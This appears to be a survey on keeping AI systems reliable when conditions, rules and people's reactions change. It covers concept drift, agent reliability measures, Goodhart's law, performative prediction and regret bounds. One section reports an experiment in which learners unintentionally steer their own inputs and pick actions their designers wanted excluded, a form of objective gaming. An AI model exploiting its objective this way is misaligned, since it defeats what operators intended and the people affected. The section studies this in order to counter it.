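# How AI systems can act reliably when conditions, rules and other agents change

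## What changes around an AI system, and what reliability means then

Engineers build and test an AI system under one set of conditions, and its users run it under others. Equipment fails, governments rewrite rules, and people and firms adjust to what the system does. Research on reliability under change covers when an AI system can keep working acceptably despite these changes, and how developers, operators and regulators can help. It draws on machine learning and safety engineering, and some of its central ideas come from economists who argued in the 1970s about why forecasts fail once governments act on them.

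A delivery firm might let AI route its vans. A statistical model predicts how many minutes each stretch of road will take. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by acting through software tools, uses those predictions to pick routes, message drivers and book loading bays. The system's environment is everything outside it that its actions affect or depend on, including streets, weather, drivers, customers, traffic rules, the booking website and other firms' routing software.

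### Three kinds of change

On Monday a burst water main closes a road. This changes the operating conditions, which are the physical and technical circumstances in which the system runs. A new date format on the booking website would also change them. On Tuesday the city bans diesel vans from its centre, which changes a constraint, a limit on what the system may or can do. By Wednesday, drivers for rival firms have noticed which roads the vans favour and crowd onto them. This is a response, a change in how people, organisations or other AI systems behave because of what the system did.

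To handle the closed road, the agent needs a current map. Retraining, which means fitting the model again on newer data, would be a slow way to learn what the agent could get from one traffic authority notice. The diesel ban is different because the model may still be perfectly accurate. A trip through the centre still takes the predicted 14 minutes, but diesel vehicles are no longer allowed to make it. Forecast errors alone would not reveal the problem, and no amount of new trip data would fix it. Someone has to enter the rule, or the agent has to look it up.

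The crowding is harder to repair because of where the change comes from. Endogenous change comes from the system's own actions, while exogenous change would have happened anyway. Fybish and Susnjak (2026) give a hospital example of each in *When Predictions Shape Reality*. An ageing population changes the mix of patients whatever software the hospital runs, but a system that sorts patients by urgency may alter when and how they arrive. The same event can have either origin. The city may have banned diesel vans to meet a clean-air target, or because the agent kept sending them past a school.

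Suppose two parallel roads, A and B, each take 20 minutes when quiet and 30 when other drivers follow the firm's vans. The vans take A, other drivers follow, and the day's records show A at 30 minutes and B at 20. The firm retrains its model, which now picks B. The other drivers move to B too, and the next day's records favour A. Each retrained model fits the previous day's traffic but picks the road that will be slow the next day, and this cycle can continue indefinitely. If roadworks had slowed A instead, retraining once would have solved the problem. Because other drivers react to its choice, the firm has to predict their reaction or spread its vans over both roads. If delay grows in proportion to traffic and other drivers split as the vans do, an even split gives everyone a 25-minute trip.

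Real settings usually mix exogenous change, where the world drifts on its own, with endogenous change, where the world reacts to the deployed model. Lee and Zrnic (2026) model this mix in *Partially Performative Prediction*, which extends performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. They conclude that exogenous change can make the best decision harder to track, because that decision keeps changing, while endogenous feedback can make it harder to find at all.

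Responses to an AI system can also be large and very hard to estimate in advance. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered*, collects estimates for self-driving vehicles. Automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average, but people travel more when travel is easier, and estimates of the extra household mileage range from 2% to 47%. The emissions saving would largely remain at the low end of that range but disappear at the high end.

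### Distribution shift and concept drift

The travel-time model receives inputs x (road, hour, weather, load) and predicts an outcome y (minutes taken). The distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution that produced the training data and the one that produces the data in use. An environment is non-stationary if its distribution or rules keep changing.

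In covariate shift, the mix of inputs, p(x), changes, but p(y|x), the outcome to expect for given inputs, stays the same. If the firm wins a contract in the suburbs, more of its trips are long, but a given trip takes as long as before. In concept drift, p(y|x) itself changes. If the city lowers a speed limit, driving the same road at the same hour might take 12 minutes instead of nine. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, adds label shift, in which outcomes become more or less common but the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same, as when an illness spreads but its symptoms don't change.

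For the suburbs, the firm needs more suburban trips in its training data, and its old trips remain good evidence. After the speed limit falls, the old trips on that road are misleading, and the firm should discard them or give them less weight. The suburban shift is also visible sooner, because a dispatcher can spot suburban addresses in the order file before a van leaves, whereas the slower road shows up only in completed trips. More generally, according to *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), a monitor can detect changed inputs without knowing outcomes, but typically needs recorded outcomes to detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes. A van firm has those outcomes by evening, while a lender may wait years to learn who defaulted.

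Researchers use the term "concept drift" inconsistently. Many apply it to any change in p(x, y), the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, and call the drift "virtual" when only the inputs change and "real" when the relation between inputs and outcomes does. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) notes that some authors reserve the term for gradual changes and call a sudden one a shift. The narrow sense, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, is the useful one here because such a change makes old data wrong. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) adds the sensible restriction that drift must be unforeseeable, which excludes regular seasonal changes such as hotter weather in summer. A firm that knows about the December rush can give its model the date as an input and needs no special alarm.

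Data can shift even when nothing in the world has changed. If a van firm's recorded trip times jump by a third, traffic may have slowed, or a software update may have broken the vans' clocks. If the clocks are broken and the firm retrains its model on those times, the model will learn the error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a changed population and a fault in the data pipeline can produce the same shift. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two sources generally improved estimates of how well the model was doing and how much a repair would help.

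### What it means to be reliable

Engineers commonly define reliability as the ability to deliver required performance over a set period under specified conditions. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) quote a version of this definition in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* and note that no standard one exists. The definition is awkward to apply to the vans because their "specified conditions" were set before the diesel ban.

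*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control to define four dimensions of reliability for AI agents. They are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which here means only that failures are limited in severity. The Princeton-based group tested agents on these dimensions and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

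Consistency means that the agent does the same thing when it is given the same task again. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues take the success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. Two routing agents can both succeed 90% of the time but differ in consistency. One always solves the same nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth, so it scores 1 on every task and 1 overall. The other solves every task nine times in ten and scores 0.64. A dispatcher can plan around the first agent by giving the tenth task to a person, but the second agent may misroute any van on any day.

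An agent's robustness is the share of its normal performance that it keeps when conditions are disturbed. If it books 90% of loading bays correctly, but only 45% after the website renames a field, its robustness is 0.5. Predictability is about whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and whether that confidence is higher when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 90% confidence on every trip and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which trips to check.

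To score severity, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability of breaking a rule by the average harm when that happens, with harm weighted 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and subtract the result from 1. This is an average, which is weaker than a bound. An agent that commits a grave breach in one run out of 100 scores 0.99, as does an agent that commits a minor breach in four runs out of 100. The researchers also report frequency and harm separately, and they keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good averages elsewhere cannot hide a rare disaster.

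A high success rate in a fixed test does not establish that an agent is reliable. Testers who run each task once cannot see variation between runs. If the tools and wording never change, the test cannot show how the agent handles such changes. The success rate also leaves out the agent's confidence and the severity of its failures, so a late parcel counts the same as a van driven into a pedestrian zone. Even a test that measured all four properties would describe only the environment on the day it ran. Flehmig and colleagues call testing before deployment a limited snapshot, and Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time.

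The study's robustness measures also cover only some of the changes that can affect the vans. The tests reorder fields, rename parameters and make tools fail, none of which changes the correct result. The diesel ban does change it, so an agent that carries on exactly as before is consistent but wrong. The study leaves out deliberate attacks as well. To be reliable, an agent has to keep its behaviour the same when a change is superficial and adjust when the change affects the correct result. When it cannot tell which kind of change it faces, it should hand over to a simpler or safer fallback mode or to a human operator.

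### Why acting is harder than predicting

A wrong forecast does no damage until someone acts on it. If a model predicts that a bridge is open and a bulletin reports that it is closed, the system revises the forecast. But if an agent sent a van of chilled food over the bridge before it closed, the food may spoil on the far side. Some actions cannot be undone, even if the system performs well on average afterwards, so the same error rate can be tolerable in one role and unacceptable in another. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant to a person who reviews its work, yet unfit to run alone.

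An AI system's actions also determine what data it will later have. The firm's vans record travel times only on roads they drive. If the agent drops a road after a closure and has no other source of news, its data will never show that the road has reopened. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar problem for lenders, whose later data cover only the loans they approved. In their more serious hospital case, a model flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge, nurses follow up, and the patients stay well. The records now show that people with these symptoms seldom come back. A model retrained on these records, with no note of the follow-up care, could classify such patients as needing no attention. Engineers can fully test a forecaster on old records, but not an agent, because the records omit the results of actions that nobody took.

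Conditions can also change between checking and acting. Suppose an agent sees at nine o'clock that a loading bay is free, and the van arrives at twenty past. If free bays fill at random moments, after an hour on average, the chance that this one has been taken is about 28%. Better perception would not reduce that risk, because the nine o'clock reading was correct. If the agent checks again two minutes before arrival and the bay is still free, the chance of losing it is only about 3%. A reservation removes the risk, provided that other drivers respect reservations.

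### Older roots in economics

Economists encountered the problem of responses long before machine learning researchers did. Charles Goodhart, while an adviser at the Bank of England, helped estimate a stable relation in Britain between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used it as one argument for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971. Banks then began to compete hard for deposits, and broad money grew far faster than the relation implied. The relation broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?*. Critics blamed lax policy, while Goodhart puts much of the blame on the change of regime. He was struck that, across countries, the relation usually failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its indicator. In a footnote to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975,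 he joked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", which is now known as Goodhart's law. Marilyn Strathern reworded it in 1997 into the popular version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, apply the idea to prediction models. Suppose a published score gives weight b to some input, and a person can inflate that input by an amount a at a cost of (c/2)a². The person gains ba, so the best choice is a = b/c, and the score rises by b²/c without any real improvement. Doubling the weight quadruples this distortion. If the van firm's software favours shops that mark parcels urgent, the firm should expect shops to mark many parcels urgent when they are not. The builder can subtract the distortion exactly in this model, but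 only because the builder knows the cost of cheating.

Robert Lucas made the more systematic argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economic models of the time treated people's behaviour as a fixed equation that a government could use to compare policies. Lucas objected that the equation summarises decisions based on people's expectations, and that a new policy changes those expectations. Suppose suppliers produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each mistakes general inflation for higher demand for its own goods. Data from a period of steady inflation will then show a dependable link between inflation and output. A government that permanently raises inflation to exploit this link gets no lasting increase in output, because suppliers come to expect the higher rate. So a model can forecast well for years and still be worthless for predicting the effects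 of a new policy. The routing model has the same problem when the firm uses it to predict what would happen if all its vans changed roads. Lucas added that responses are more predictable when policy follows stable rules that people understand.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on how AI systems cope with such change comes from very different sources. Mathematical theory gives exact conditions under which a method works, but only for environments simple enough to meet them. In benchmark experiments, researchers can change one thing, such as a field name in a database, and observe what an agent does, though in a setting they built themselves. Field experiments record how real people respond, usually on one platform and for a limited time. Studies of adapting opponents examine behavior that, unlike ordinary traffic, deliberately targets a system's weak spots. Long-run records come closest to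 measuring reliability as engineers define it, but they seldom include a comparison with what would have happened without the system, and they tend to omit systems that failed early. An incident report can prove that a failure is possible and sometimes explain it, but it can't show how common the failure is. Surveys and legal texts cover what operators report doing and what regulators require of them, but other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether any of it works.

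## Theory of environments that react to the system

Standard machine learning theory assumes that data come from a fixed distribution that does not depend on the model. That assumption fails for a travel-time forecast that drivers read before they choose a road. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) replaced the fixed distribution with one that depends on the model in use. Most later theory on reacting environments starts from this framework.

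Decades before Goodhart and Lucas, economists asked whether a public forecast could come true. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the question to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behavior and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a correct public forecast exists whenever the outcome responds continuously to the forecast. On a plot of the outcome against the forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. The argument doesn't show how to find that point.

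### Stable and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) of inputs and outcomes that appears once people use that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on one case z. The model's performative risk, PR(θ), is the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ). Because both the loss and the distribution depend on θ, changing the model changes both its forecasts and the data used to score them.

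A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, where each model is judged on the data that it would itself produce.

An operator can check stability by collecting current data, retraining, and seeing whether the new model does better. Checking optimality is much harder because it requires knowing how the environment would have reacted to every other model (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber because the data are consistent with the model even if a better one exists.

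### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues study the usual response to shifting data, which is to retrain on whatever the latest model produced, deploy the result and repeat. They prove that this process converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution moves for each unit of change in the parameters. This movement is measured by the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum upward curvature, and the smoothness β limits how fast the loss's slope changes when the data or parameters change. For a given shift in the data, the retrained model moves less when γ is large and can move more when β is large. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

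Suppose an app forecasts a road's delay, in minutes beyond the usual travel time. When it publishes a forecast f, the actual delay averages 10 + a·f. If drivers avoid roads that the app calls slow, a is negative and the forecast is self-defeating. Retraining with squared error sets the next forecast to the average delay just observed. Squared error has β = γ = 2, so the threshold is 1, and the sensitivity is the absolute value of a.

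Suppose the first forecast is 10, which would be right if nobody reacted. With a = −0.5, the forecasts run 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 and settle near 6.67. With a = −1.5, they run 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25 and do not settle. A forecast of 4 would still be correct in that case, because if the app published it, the figure would average 10 − 6 = 4. But each retraining overshoots 4, and the distance from it grows by half every time.

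If drivers react this strongly, retraining twice as often only makes the swings happen twice as fast, and using more data per round doesn't help either. This matters because operators commonly rely on retraining to fix any distribution shift. Past the threshold, retraining may still converge in some environments, but convergence is not guaranteed. It also depends on the other assumptions. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a loss that is smooth but not strongly convex, in which retraining flips between 1 and −1 forever, however weak the reaction.

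One remedy is to penalize large parameters, which increases the curvature of the loss. For the road with a = −1.5, a penalty of f² halves every retrained forecast, and the sequence now converges to 2.86. But the actual figure then averages 5.71, so the app's forecast settles at half the actual average.

### A forecast can be accurate and still not be the best

In the road example, the stable forecast is also optimal if day-to-day noise stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show how stable and optimal forecasts can differ. An input x is +1 or −1, and the chance that y = 1 is 1/2 + (m + e·t)x. The model predicts this chance to be 1/2 + t·x. The link between x and y without any reaction is m, t is how strongly the model relies on x, and e is how strongly each forecast shifts the outcome towards itself.

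Retraining replaces t with m + e·t, so the stable point is m/(1 − e). The average squared error works out at 1/4 − 2mt + (1 − 2e)t², which is lowest at m/(1 − 2e). With m = 0.1 and e = 0.25:

| Model | t | Forecast when x = +1 | Actual chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reaction | 0.100 | 60.0% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.133 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| Optimal | 0.200 | 70.0% | 65.0% | 0.2300 |

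The optimal model's 70% forecast is five points too high, but publishing it makes the outcome more predictable, and that gain outweighs the added error. Retraining would correct for the five points, moving t from 0.2 to 0.15, then to 0.1375, and back towards 0.133.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting current conditions better, from steering, which means shifting the data toward conditions where errors are smaller. Standard machine learning theory covers only learning. They use the term "performative power" for how much a platform can steer people, and for real platforms this is a question to answer with field experiments.

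Stable parameters are close to optimal when the reaction is weak. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. When the reaction is strong, the gap can be large, and finding the optimum is hard because performative risk can be non-convex even when the loss and the reaction are both well behaved. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) reports that most research still aims for stability, since optimality needs much stricter conditions.

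### People who pay to change their inputs

In strategic classification, people change the inputs a model uses, at some cost to themselves, without changing the quality it is meant to detect. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and Contestant then changes an input if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants to classify people by their original inputs. In the paper's example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but parents who learn that an admissions office counts books can fill an attic with unread ones.

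Suppose a school place is worth £200 to a family, a book costs £2, and the school wants to admit families that already own at least 50 books. If it publishes a cutoff of 50, a family with none can get in by spending £100. If it publishes a cutoff of 149, a family with 50 buys another 99 for £198, while a family with 49 would have to spend the full £200 and so gains nothing by applying. The school now admits exactly the families it wants, but many of them had to buy books they had no other use for. The school also has to know what a place is worth to set the right cutoff. If a place is worth £300, a family with no books will pay £298 to reach 149.

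Raising the cutoff works because the cost here is separable, meaning it depends only on the difference between a value for the new inputs and a value for the old ones. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient, near-optimal method for such costs. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the separability assumption strong and somewhat unrealistic. Hardt and colleagues also tested their method with incorrect cost estimates, using data on review spam from the Brazilian social network Apontador. It still beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed the classifier only a little.

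A classifier that ignores gaming can become little better than guessing. In a simulation in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), gaming reduced such a classifier's accuracy from 81% to about 54%, where guessing would have scored 50%. A method that anticipated gaming, and could handle a wider range of gaming costs, came close to the accuracy without gaming on every dataset tried. The simulated people followed a formula, so the experiment shows how much gaming could reduce accuracy, but not how much real applicants would game the classifier.

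Perdomo and colleagues treat strategic classification as a special case of their framework, in which Jury's best rule is the performatively optimal model. With the quadratic cost of cheating in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, (c/2)a², the sensitivity ε is 1/c. Sensitivity therefore rises as c falls, and retraining is no longer dependable once c is small enough. The general framework requires less knowledge of people than the game does. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) points out that the framework assumes reactions are smooth, whereas strategic models start from what people want. A school that knows only the sensitivity can tell whether retraining will settle, but it can't calculate that the cutoff should be 149.

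### Predictions that change the outcome

A loan applicant who rearranges a few accounts before applying changes the lender's inputs. A lender that charges more because of a high risk score may change the outcome by causing the borrower to default. Researchers call the second effect outcome performativity, where the inputs stay the same but the outcome depends on both the inputs and the prediction. In a medical example from Fybish and Susnjak, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient dies.

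Replacing a model is risky when its predictions affect outcomes. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) consider outcomes equal to some function of the inputs plus α times the prediction. Suppose a lender learns to predict defaults from records made under an old scoring model, then switches to a new one. With squared error, the extra loss is α² times the average squared difference between the two models' scores. If α is 0.4 and the new model scores everyone ten points lower, each of the lender's predictions of default will be off by four points. More records from the old model would not reduce that error.

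The natural fix is to log every prediction and treat it as another input. This fails if the old model always gave the same score to the same kind of applicant, because the records then cannot separate the effect of the score from the effect of the applicant's characteristics. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that some randomness in the scores solves this problem. Coarse scores can also help, since applicants just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but receive different predictions. To replace its model safely, a lender has to start keeping such records well in advance.

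Perdomo (2025) returns to Morgenstern's question for this setting in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, and proves that an efficient algorithm can find valid forecasts for any reaction to them, even one with sudden jumps, provided that outcomes are bounded and the forecaster may randomise. Valid forecasts match average outcomes, even within groups of people and among cases with the same forecast.

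A valid forecast can be useless. Imagine a rating agency so trusted that a bank fails with exactly the probability that the agency publishes. Every forecast is then valid, but a forecast of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible here, and gives no information about which banks will survive. Perdomo proves more generally that a forecast can pass every such test of validity while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible performative risk. Minimising error isn't enough either. Forecasts of 0% and 100% both have zero error, though every bank survives under the first and fails under the second, so somebody has to decide which outcome is wanted.

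### Memory, thresholds and small samples

The basic framework assumes that the environment's reaction depends only on the current model. If an operator withdraws a model and brings it back a year later, it must produce the same data as before. But people who have learned to game a credit score don't forget how when the model is withdrawn. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model.

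When the environment has memory, the condition for retraining to converge is stricter. It becomes ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, which for squared error means a sensitivity ε below 1/2 instead of below 1. In one example, today's outcome is 1 + ε times yesterday's outcome + ε times today's forecast. With ε = 0.6, forecasts that start at 1 rise to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the term for yesterday's outcome, they would settle at 2.5. An operator who measured only the immediate reaction to a new model would wrongly expect retraining to converge.

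Groups can also react at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants using credit records of 18,357 people, copied into three groups. One group responded to the current model and the other two to older ones. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Waiting for the slower groups to catch up before retraining only reduced the gap to 2.09%. Waiting required less retraining, but the system took longer overall to settle.

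Even this version assumes a fixed rule for how the environment moves from one state to the next. Lee and Zrnic relax that assumption by letting the environment also drift independently of the model. Brown and colleagues concede that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed rule exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They advise reading their guarantees as a conditional claim that retraining is sensible if the environment doesn't react too strongly to its history or to the model.

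Cutoffs cause a different problem because a small change in the model can have a large effect. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Graduation rates jump at that threshold, and a tiny change in the model can move a student across it. In the simplest such case, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is at most 1/2 and 0 when it is higher. No single forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1, much as the van firm alternated between roads A and B.

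Finding a stable model can also be intractable when the environment reacts smoothly. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), finding a single stable model goes sharply from easy to PPAD-hard as the reaction strengthens. PPAD-hard problems are at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by choosing at random among T successive models. They produce these models with a no-regret learner, whose average loss over time approaches or falls below that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on the whole history, instead of only the latest data, has this property for strongly convex losses. If the operator picks one of the T models at random for each use, no fixed model beats the mixture on the data the mixture produces by more than the learner's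 total regret divided by T. This bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, however the environment reacts. The result extends to environments with memory and to several firms whose models affect one another's data.

Ordinary retraining fails badly on the road with a = −1.5, but a modest change, retraining on all past days, gives forecasts of 10, −5, 6.25, 4.375 and 4.14, which approach the correct value of 4. In general, though, the guarantee covers only the mixture. A lender that used a mixture might treat identical applicants differently depending on the draw, and a stable mixture can still be a poor one, for the same reason that a stable model can.

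The original condition suits neural networks poorly because it measures changes in parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on the predictions instead. This is also more realistic, since borrowers react to their scores and never see the network's weights.

Much of the theory also assumes that the operator sees the whole population. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines what a routing company can learn from a trial in San Francisco before it releases a model across the Bay Area. In the worst case, drivers in the trial behave as the model predicts, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite. The paper's limits on the resulting error depend on the number of drivers in the trial and on the share who changed route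 because of the forecasts, which the company can observe. The larger that share, the weaker the guarantee and the less the company can conclude from its data.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate this with German labour records from 1975 to 2017, in a setting where predictions of long-term unemployment determine who gets job training. They also find that retraining on a sample that has already reacted can improve the guarantee. All of these are worst-case limits, and actual errors may be far smaller.

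### Learners that gain by changing their own inputs

So far the operator has chosen the model and the environment has reacted. A learning algorithm can also learn to steer its environment without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a learner's inputs that the learner itself causes. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

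Such a shift may be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted. Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would exploit an opportunity that its designers did not want it to use. They built a prediction task with two random targets, both averaging zero, so forecasting zero for each minimizes the expected error in the current round. But if the learner forecasts more than 0.5 for one target, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now but makes the next round easier.

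Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited the opportunity, because it adjusts only to the current error, not to later effects. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that happened to make their own later forecasting easier scored well and were copied. With large populations, the learners often forecast above 0.5, although the researchers had not changed the loss.

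A second task showed that training a learner to maximize only immediate reward does not guarantee that it will ignore future reward. Learners could choose an action that lost half a point immediately but earned one point in the next round. Because they were set to count only immediate reward, they should have avoided it. Population-based training often led them to choose it anyway. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in three of five runs, even without a population. Q-learning tended to repeat actions, so the losing choice usually coincided with the reward from the previous one, and the method attributed that reward to the current choice.

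The researchers also simulated a news service in which recommendations changed readers' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also shifted the audience faster and changed readers' interests more. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift only when accuracy exceeded about 60%, which suggests that weak learners could not find a way to raise accuracy by shifting the audience. The simulation had built-in drift and used a very small network, so it cannot show how often commercial recommenders shift their audiences.

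To counter this, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners among copies of the environment, so that any benefit from changing one copy went to the next learner in that copy. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in most versions of the two small tasks, but it did not work in the news simulation.

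## Theory of how well a learner can keep up with change

Unlike performative prediction, a second body of theory concerns how closely any learner can follow change, whatever its cause. The two can lead to opposite advice. Retraining on all past days stabilized traffic on the road where drivers overreact to the forecast. But if delays there were rising steadily for an outside reason, such as new housing nearby, an average over the whole history would fall further behind the actual delay every day.

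### How much old data to keep

Suppose a quantity rises by 0.1 a day, and each day's measurement of it carries random noise with a variance of 1. A forecaster who doesn't know about the trend predicts the next value with the average of the last w measurements. Averaging reduces the variance from noise to 1/w. But the measurements are (w + 1)/2 days old on average, so the forecast lags by 0.05(w + 1). The expected squared error, beyond the noise in the new measurement itself, is

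1/w + (0.05(w + 1))².

| Days averaged (w) | Error from noise | Error from lag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 2.40 | 2.44 |

A forecaster who uses a month of data does worse here than one who uses only yesterday's measurement. The best window depends on the speed of the drift, so choosing a window means guessing how fast the quantity will change. If the quantity rose eight times more slowly, the best window would be 23 days and the error would fall to about 0.07. With no drift, more data would always be better.

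The best method also depends on the shape of the change. A forecaster who knew that the rise was steady could fit a line through the data and remove the lag. After a sudden jump of 3 in an otherwise constant quantity, fitting a line would not help much, but averaging over a short window would. A week after the jump, a five-day average has caught up, while a 30-day average is still 2.3 too low.

### Regret and the variation budget

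Learning theorists measure performance by regret, the extra loss a learner incurs compared with a benchmark. For static regret, the benchmark is the single action that would have done best over all rounds. Dynamic regret uses the best action in each round, which is a much harder standard to meet when conditions change.

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example of the gap between static and dynamic regret. The loss from action x is x² in the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x in the second half, so the best action moves from 0 to 1. The best fixed action is 1/2, and its loss is 0.25 higher than the best action's in every round. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner with the same total loss as this fixed action would have no static regret but a dynamic regret of 250.

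The lowest achievable dynamic regret depends on how much the losses change. To measure this, Besbes and colleagues find the largest change in any action's loss from one round to the next, then add these changes up over all rounds. The variation budget V is a cap on the total, which can come from one large jump or many small steps.

For convex losses, whose graphs curve upwards or run straight, the best achievable dynamic regret over T rounds provably grows as V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) in the worst case, where V is the total change in the losses, if the learner gets a noisy reading of the loss's slope at the action it chose. Dividing by T gives an average regret per round of (V/T)^(1/3), which depends on the average change per round, V/T.

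With T = 1,000 rounds and V = 1, the formula gives a total regret of 100, or 0.1 per round, up to a constant factor. If V stays at 1 over a million rounds, the average falls to 0.01. In an unchanging environment, regret grows as √T, so the average at T = 1,000 is about 0.03 per round.

If V grows as fast as T, the average never falls. With V = T/10, it is 0.46 after both a thousand rounds and a million. With V = T, it is 1, which guarantees nothing if losses lie between 0 and 1. Besbes and colleagues prove that whenever V grows in proportion to T, so does the worst-case regret of any method. The steadily rising quantity above is a mild case, in which the forecaster's error stays at about 0.29 however long the forecasts continue. Engineers can do better in such cases if they know the form of the change, and standard tracking methods such as the Kalman filter rely on that knowledge.

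A learner can achieve the best rate by running an algorithm that does well against the best fixed action and restarting it every Δ rounds, which discards what it learned earlier. If the algorithm's static regret over Δ rounds is √Δ, the dynamic regret is at most (T/Δ)·√Δ + 2ΔV. With T = 1,000 and V = 1, restarting every 40 rounds gives a bound of 238. Restarting every 10 rounds gives 336, because the algorithm keeps starting from scratch, and never restarting gives 2,032, because it keeps relying on old data. Restarting generalizes the averaging window, and the operator again needs to know roughly how much change to expect.

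The bound holds even if each new loss depends on what the learner has done, so it covers reactions to the learner as well as changes the learner didn't cause, as long as the total change stays within the budget. However, regret compares the learner's actions with alternatives under the losses that actually occurred, not the losses that would have followed if the learner had acted differently. Low regret is therefore closer to performative stability than to performative optimality, and a learner can have low regret while provoking reactions that leave everyone worse off.

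### Constraints that move

Rules and capacities can change, not only losses. In the usual model, a learner picks an action x each round and only then learns that round's loss and constraint. The constraint has the form g(x) ≤ 0, and a positive g(x) is the size of the violation. A delivery agent would face this problem if it had to plan each day's routes before the city published that day's emissions limit.

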